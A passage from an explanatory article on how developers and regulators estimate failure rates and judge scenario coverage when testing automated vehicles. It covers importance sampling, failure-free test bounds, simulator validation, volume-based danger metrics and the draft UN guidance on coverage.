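Suppose the developer runs 10,000 tests, drawing half of them at random from A's critical cut-ins and half from the rest. Failures inside the set get a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and failures outside it a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. On average, the tests produce 50 failures inside the set and 0.5 outside. The estimate then averages (50 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 1.96) / 10,000, or 2.98 per 10,000, which is the true value.

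The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, only if q(x) is above zero for every scenario that can occur in traffic and in which the vehicle can fail. A developer who draws all the tests from C breaks this condition. The estimate then settles at 2.0 per 10,000, which is a third too low, and running more tests makes the developer more confident in it without correcting the error.

Sampling outside C as well removes the bias, but the estimate from a single campaign can still be far off. With half the tests outside C, there is a 61% chance that none of them fails, and the estimate will then usually be close to 2.0. The problem is much worse if only 100 of the 10,000 tests are outside C. In 99 campaigns out of 100, none of those tests would fail. In the remaining one, a single failure would have a weight of 98 and push the estimate to more than 30 times the true value. Feng and colleagues'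 method, which draws a small share of its tests from outside the scenario library, can have this problem if the vehicle has faults that the library misses.

The correction also requires both probabilities. The traffic probability p(x) comes from recordings, and if the cut-ins that A flags make up 4% of the total rather than 2%, their contribution doubles. The selection probability q(x) is easy to state for a random draw but not for an algorithm that searches for progressively worse cases. Zhao and colleagues note that testers usually generate scenarios with some search method of this kind, and that importance sampling works when testers know or can approximate the distribution the method draws from. Otherwise, the failures it finds can't be converted into a rate.

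### When to stop testing

A coverage target gives a simple stopping rule, which is to test until the figure reaches 95% or 100%. Zhao and colleagues argue that the rule should depend on how much remaining risk the assessors will accept. For the scenarios outside C, the calculation is the one for failure-free miles, with scenarios in place of miles. If f is the failure probability there and n random tests produce no failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that f is no higher than about

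−ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If 3,000 random cut-ins from outside A's set produce no failure, their failure rate f is at most 0.1%. Cut-ins outside the set make up 98% of the total, so they could still contribute 9.8 failures per 10,000 cut-ins, almost five times as many as the critical set. Lowering that limit to 2.0 per 10,000 takes 14,700 tests without a failure. A single failure in n tests raises the upper bound on f from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

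The bound holds only if test scenarios are sampled as often as they occur in traffic. It does not hold if the tests are spread evenly over a grid or chosen because they are interesting. The bound also applies to only one version of the software. Suppose a vehicle's failure rate is exactly at the limit, and after each failed campaign its developer makes a change that leaves the rate the same and draws a new sample. Each campaign has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. An assessor who sees only the successful campaign would be misled, so the developer has to report the failed ones too.

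Bayesian methods can reduce the number of tests by using what the developer already knows. Zhao and colleagues describe one such method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, which needs only partial prior knowledge and assumes the worst case consistent with it. The result is still only as reliable as the evidence for that prior knowledge.

Thousands of tests are practical only in simulation, so the bound applies only to the simulated vehicle unless the developer can show that simulated results closely match road results. Zhao and colleagues propose a check for this and illustrate it with invented numbers, counting near-misses as failures. In their example, a vehicle has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator passes if there is at least a 95% probability that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. The probability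 is 83%, and it rises to 91% when the testers double the number of simulated runs. An improved simulator with 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs narrowly passes.

The testers then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval applies to the simulator, while the 500 road scenarios on their own are compatible with rates from about 1.8% to 5.0%. Comparing the simulator with the road sample is an even weaker check for crashes, because a small sample will normally contain none, and a simulator that wrongly produces none would match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers also need evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well it was built.

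### Volume instead of probability

It is hard to estimate how likely every kind of scenario is in traffic. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) avoids these estimates by measuring *volume*, the share of all possible scenarios that are dangerous for a given vehicle. A scenario is dangerous if its lowest time to collision (TTC) is at or below a chosen threshold. For car-following, the possible scenarios include gaps from 5 to 100 m, speeds from 0 to 40 m/s, and a leader that brakes at up to 4 m/s² or accelerates at up to 2 m/s². A program draws up to a million of these scenarios at random, simulates the vehicle in each one and counts the dangerous ones. Every scenario is equally likely to be drawn, so dangerous cases are no longer rare.

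The share of dangerous scenarios depends heavily on how the researchers set up the scenario space. With a TTC threshold of one second, the share for the same vehicle model rose from 3.6% to 17.2% when they lengthened the scenarios from 0.2 to 5 seconds, because a longer scenario has more moments at which the TTC can drop below the threshold. The parameter ranges and the threshold also matter. At a single instant, with the gap ranging from 0 to 100 m and each car's speed from 0 to 40 m/s, the TTC is below one second in 6.7% of the space. Extending the gap range to 200 m halves the share to 3.3%, while raising the threshold to 1.5 seconds in the original space increases it to 10%.

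Zhou and colleagues intend the share for ranking vehicles tested in the same space and warn against comparing it with a crash rate. They argue that it will rank highly automated vehicles in about the same order as crash probability would, provided that the scenarios in which only one of the two vehicles is in danger are about equally likely in traffic. They expect this condition to hold because, in their view, good vehicles differ only in a few improbable borderline cases.

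Improbable scenarios can differ enormously in probability. Suppose vehicle X is in danger in 1% of the scenario space and vehicle Y in 2%, but X's dangerous scenarios make up one in 10,000 of those in real traffic and Y's one in 10 million. Measured by volume, the share of the space in which a vehicle is in danger, X is safer, although it would be in danger 1,000 times as often. Volume can be useful for comparing versions of one controller, because their dangerous scenarios probably lie close together, but it is much less convincing for comparing vehicles with different weaknesses.

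The choice of metric also seems to have affected a ranking of six production cars. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple model to each car's adaptive cruise control and found that the safest car by volume had the shortest desired time gap, 0.47 seconds. They attribute its safety ranking to its strong response to differences in speed, which appear in the TTC formula. In the fitted model, the car hardly responds to the gap itself, since a gap 10 m too short changes its acceleration by about 0.01 m/s². Following closely at a matching speed does not count as dangerous under TTC, so the car could well have ranked lower under a definition of danger based on time headway.

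### Different scenarios with the same crash

A campaign can also look broader than it is because many of its scenarios test the same thing. In *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) search for critical scenarios that differ from one another. At the intersection they study, two cars arrive from opposite directions and take the same exit. The ego vehicle drives at a steady 5 m/s, and the search varies when each car enters and how fast the other car drives.

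The search is a genetic algorithm, which starts with 500 candidate scenarios and combines and alters them over 60 generations. It scores each candidate by how close the cars come or, if they collide, by the speed of the collision. To avoid ending up with 500 copies of the worst case, it groups similar scenarios and keeps the most critical one in each group.

The results then depend on how "similar" is defined. The researchers compared two versions, one that groups scenarios by their parameters and one that groups them by two angles at the most critical moment: the difference between the cars' headings and the direction of the other car from the ego vehicle. In the run described in detail, the version based on parameters found six scenarios, but only two kinds of side-on encounter. The version based on angles found four scenarios, all of different kinds, including rear-end collisions that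 the other version had missed. Counting scenarios would rank the version based on parameters higher, although it found half as many kinds of crash.

Javanmardi and colleagues also report greater average diversity over ten runs, but they measured it with the same two angles that one version used for grouping, which gave that version an advantage. The number of kinds depends on another threshold. With their settings, two crashes from the same direction count as similar if the headings differ by less than about 24 degrees. The ego vehicle never brakes or swerves, so a real system might easily avoid some of the crashes. The method is still a good way to remove near-duplicates from a test set before calculating its coverage, as long as the developer states which features make two scenarios different.

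### Coverage in the draft UN guidance

The guidance for the new UN rules on driverless systems may explain how to evaluate coverage. Under a European Commission proposal of 30 April 2026, listed by UNECE, the evaluation would consider four items and their interdependencies: the operational environment, behavioural competency, the type or category of scenario, and compliance with the rules of the road. According to a footnote in the proposal, no single item can robustly document coverage.

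The reference to interdependencies matters because, without it, a manufacturer could test cut-ins only on dry roads and drive in the rain only when no other car was nearby. Both "cut-in" and "rain" would count as covered, but the vehicle would never have faced a cut-in on a wet road. None of the four items directly concerns how dangerous a scenario is, so a set of low-risk scenarios could satisfy them all. The rules require systems to perform in critical situations, but a manufacturer still has to decide which situations are critical.

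It is unclear whether the footnote is still in the guidance. According to UNECE, the working party on automated vehicles considered a revised version in September 2026 and sent it on for discussion in November. GlobalAutoRegs says the 13 November version deals with safety cases, test environments and monitoring, among other topics. Its summary does not mention coverage, but the footnote could have been kept without appearing there.

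The guidance would not be binding even with the footnote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to state that the text adds no requirements, its examples are optional, and authorities should assess each safety case on its own merits.

A second proposal from 30 April concerns tests of the fall-back response, which is what a system does when it can no longer continue driving normally. According to UNECE, it encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and to justify how many they used. The proposal also deletes a reference to statistical methods for judging the sample size. That seems a mistake, because the explanation is much more useful with a calculation. If a system passes 20 random tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 14%. Passing 2,000 would lower that limit to 0.15%.

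### Making coverage claims easier to check

The easiest remedy is to publish the definition along with the figure. "95% coverage of critical cut-ins" could become "190 of the 200 cut-ins in which the time to collision at constant speed fell below 1.5 seconds, out of 10,000 cut-ins recorded on German motorways". Publishing a bad definition doesn't improve it, but outsiders can then see what the developer left out, apply the same rule to other recordings, or object to the threshold. The developer also has to give the software version and state whether the threshold was set before or after the tests.

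The definition matters more when databases are shared. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the UN working party set up a task force on exchanging information relevant to scenarios. If its members exchange scenarios labelled "critical" without the metric and threshold behind the label, they will be combining scenarios labelled under different definitions.

Developers can also recalculate coverage with other thresholds and metrics without running new tests. In the single-instant example above, a campaign that covered every case with a TTC below one second would cover only two-thirds of the cases below 1.5 seconds. Even where coverage changes a lot, covering the missing cases may take few additional tests. The developer with 95% coverage by A and as little as 37.5% by B needs only 50 more tests to cover both lists completely.

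This check can give false reassurance if all the metrics fail to capture the same kind of danger. TTC, required deceleration and the brake threat number, for example, would not register a pedestrian hidden behind a van, whatever thresholds the developer tries. At least one of the alternative metrics should therefore measure a different source of danger, such as blocked views or the weaknesses of the vehicle's own sensors.

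A third remedy is to filter in stages, starting with a broad filter such as worst-case TTC or a union of several metrics. The developer then simulates the remaining cases, varying the behaviour of the other road users, and applies a stricter filter to the results to select the few cases that justify a track test. The strict definition is then no longer the only factor that determines which cases the developer examines, though it still determines how most of the money is spent.

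Filtering in stages works only if the broad filter misses very little, and the developer can test this by sampling what it discards. Suppose the broad filter keeps 1,000 of 10,000 cut-ins, and the strict filter selects 100 of those for track testing. Reviewers then examine a random 300 of the 9,000 discarded cut-ins and find none critical. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the discarded cut-ins, or 90 cases, could still be critical, which is nearly as many as the developer is testing on the track. Examining 3,000 and still finding none critical would reduce the limit to about nine.

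If the reviewers use time-to-collision (TTC) to judge the cut-ins that a TTC filter discarded, they will only confirm the filter's decisions. They can avoid this by running those cut-ins with the actual driving software and counting failures. A failure outside the critical set is evidence that the set is incomplete, whatever definition was used to produce the set.

An approval authority could itself draw part of the sample, so that the developer can't tune the system to known tests. The draft UN guidance seems to allow this. One proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors choose scenarios for confirmatory tests inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or outside it, considering the claims in the safety case. An assessor who reads a claim of 95% coverage could then use some of those tests to check the cut-ins that the manufacturer's definition left out.
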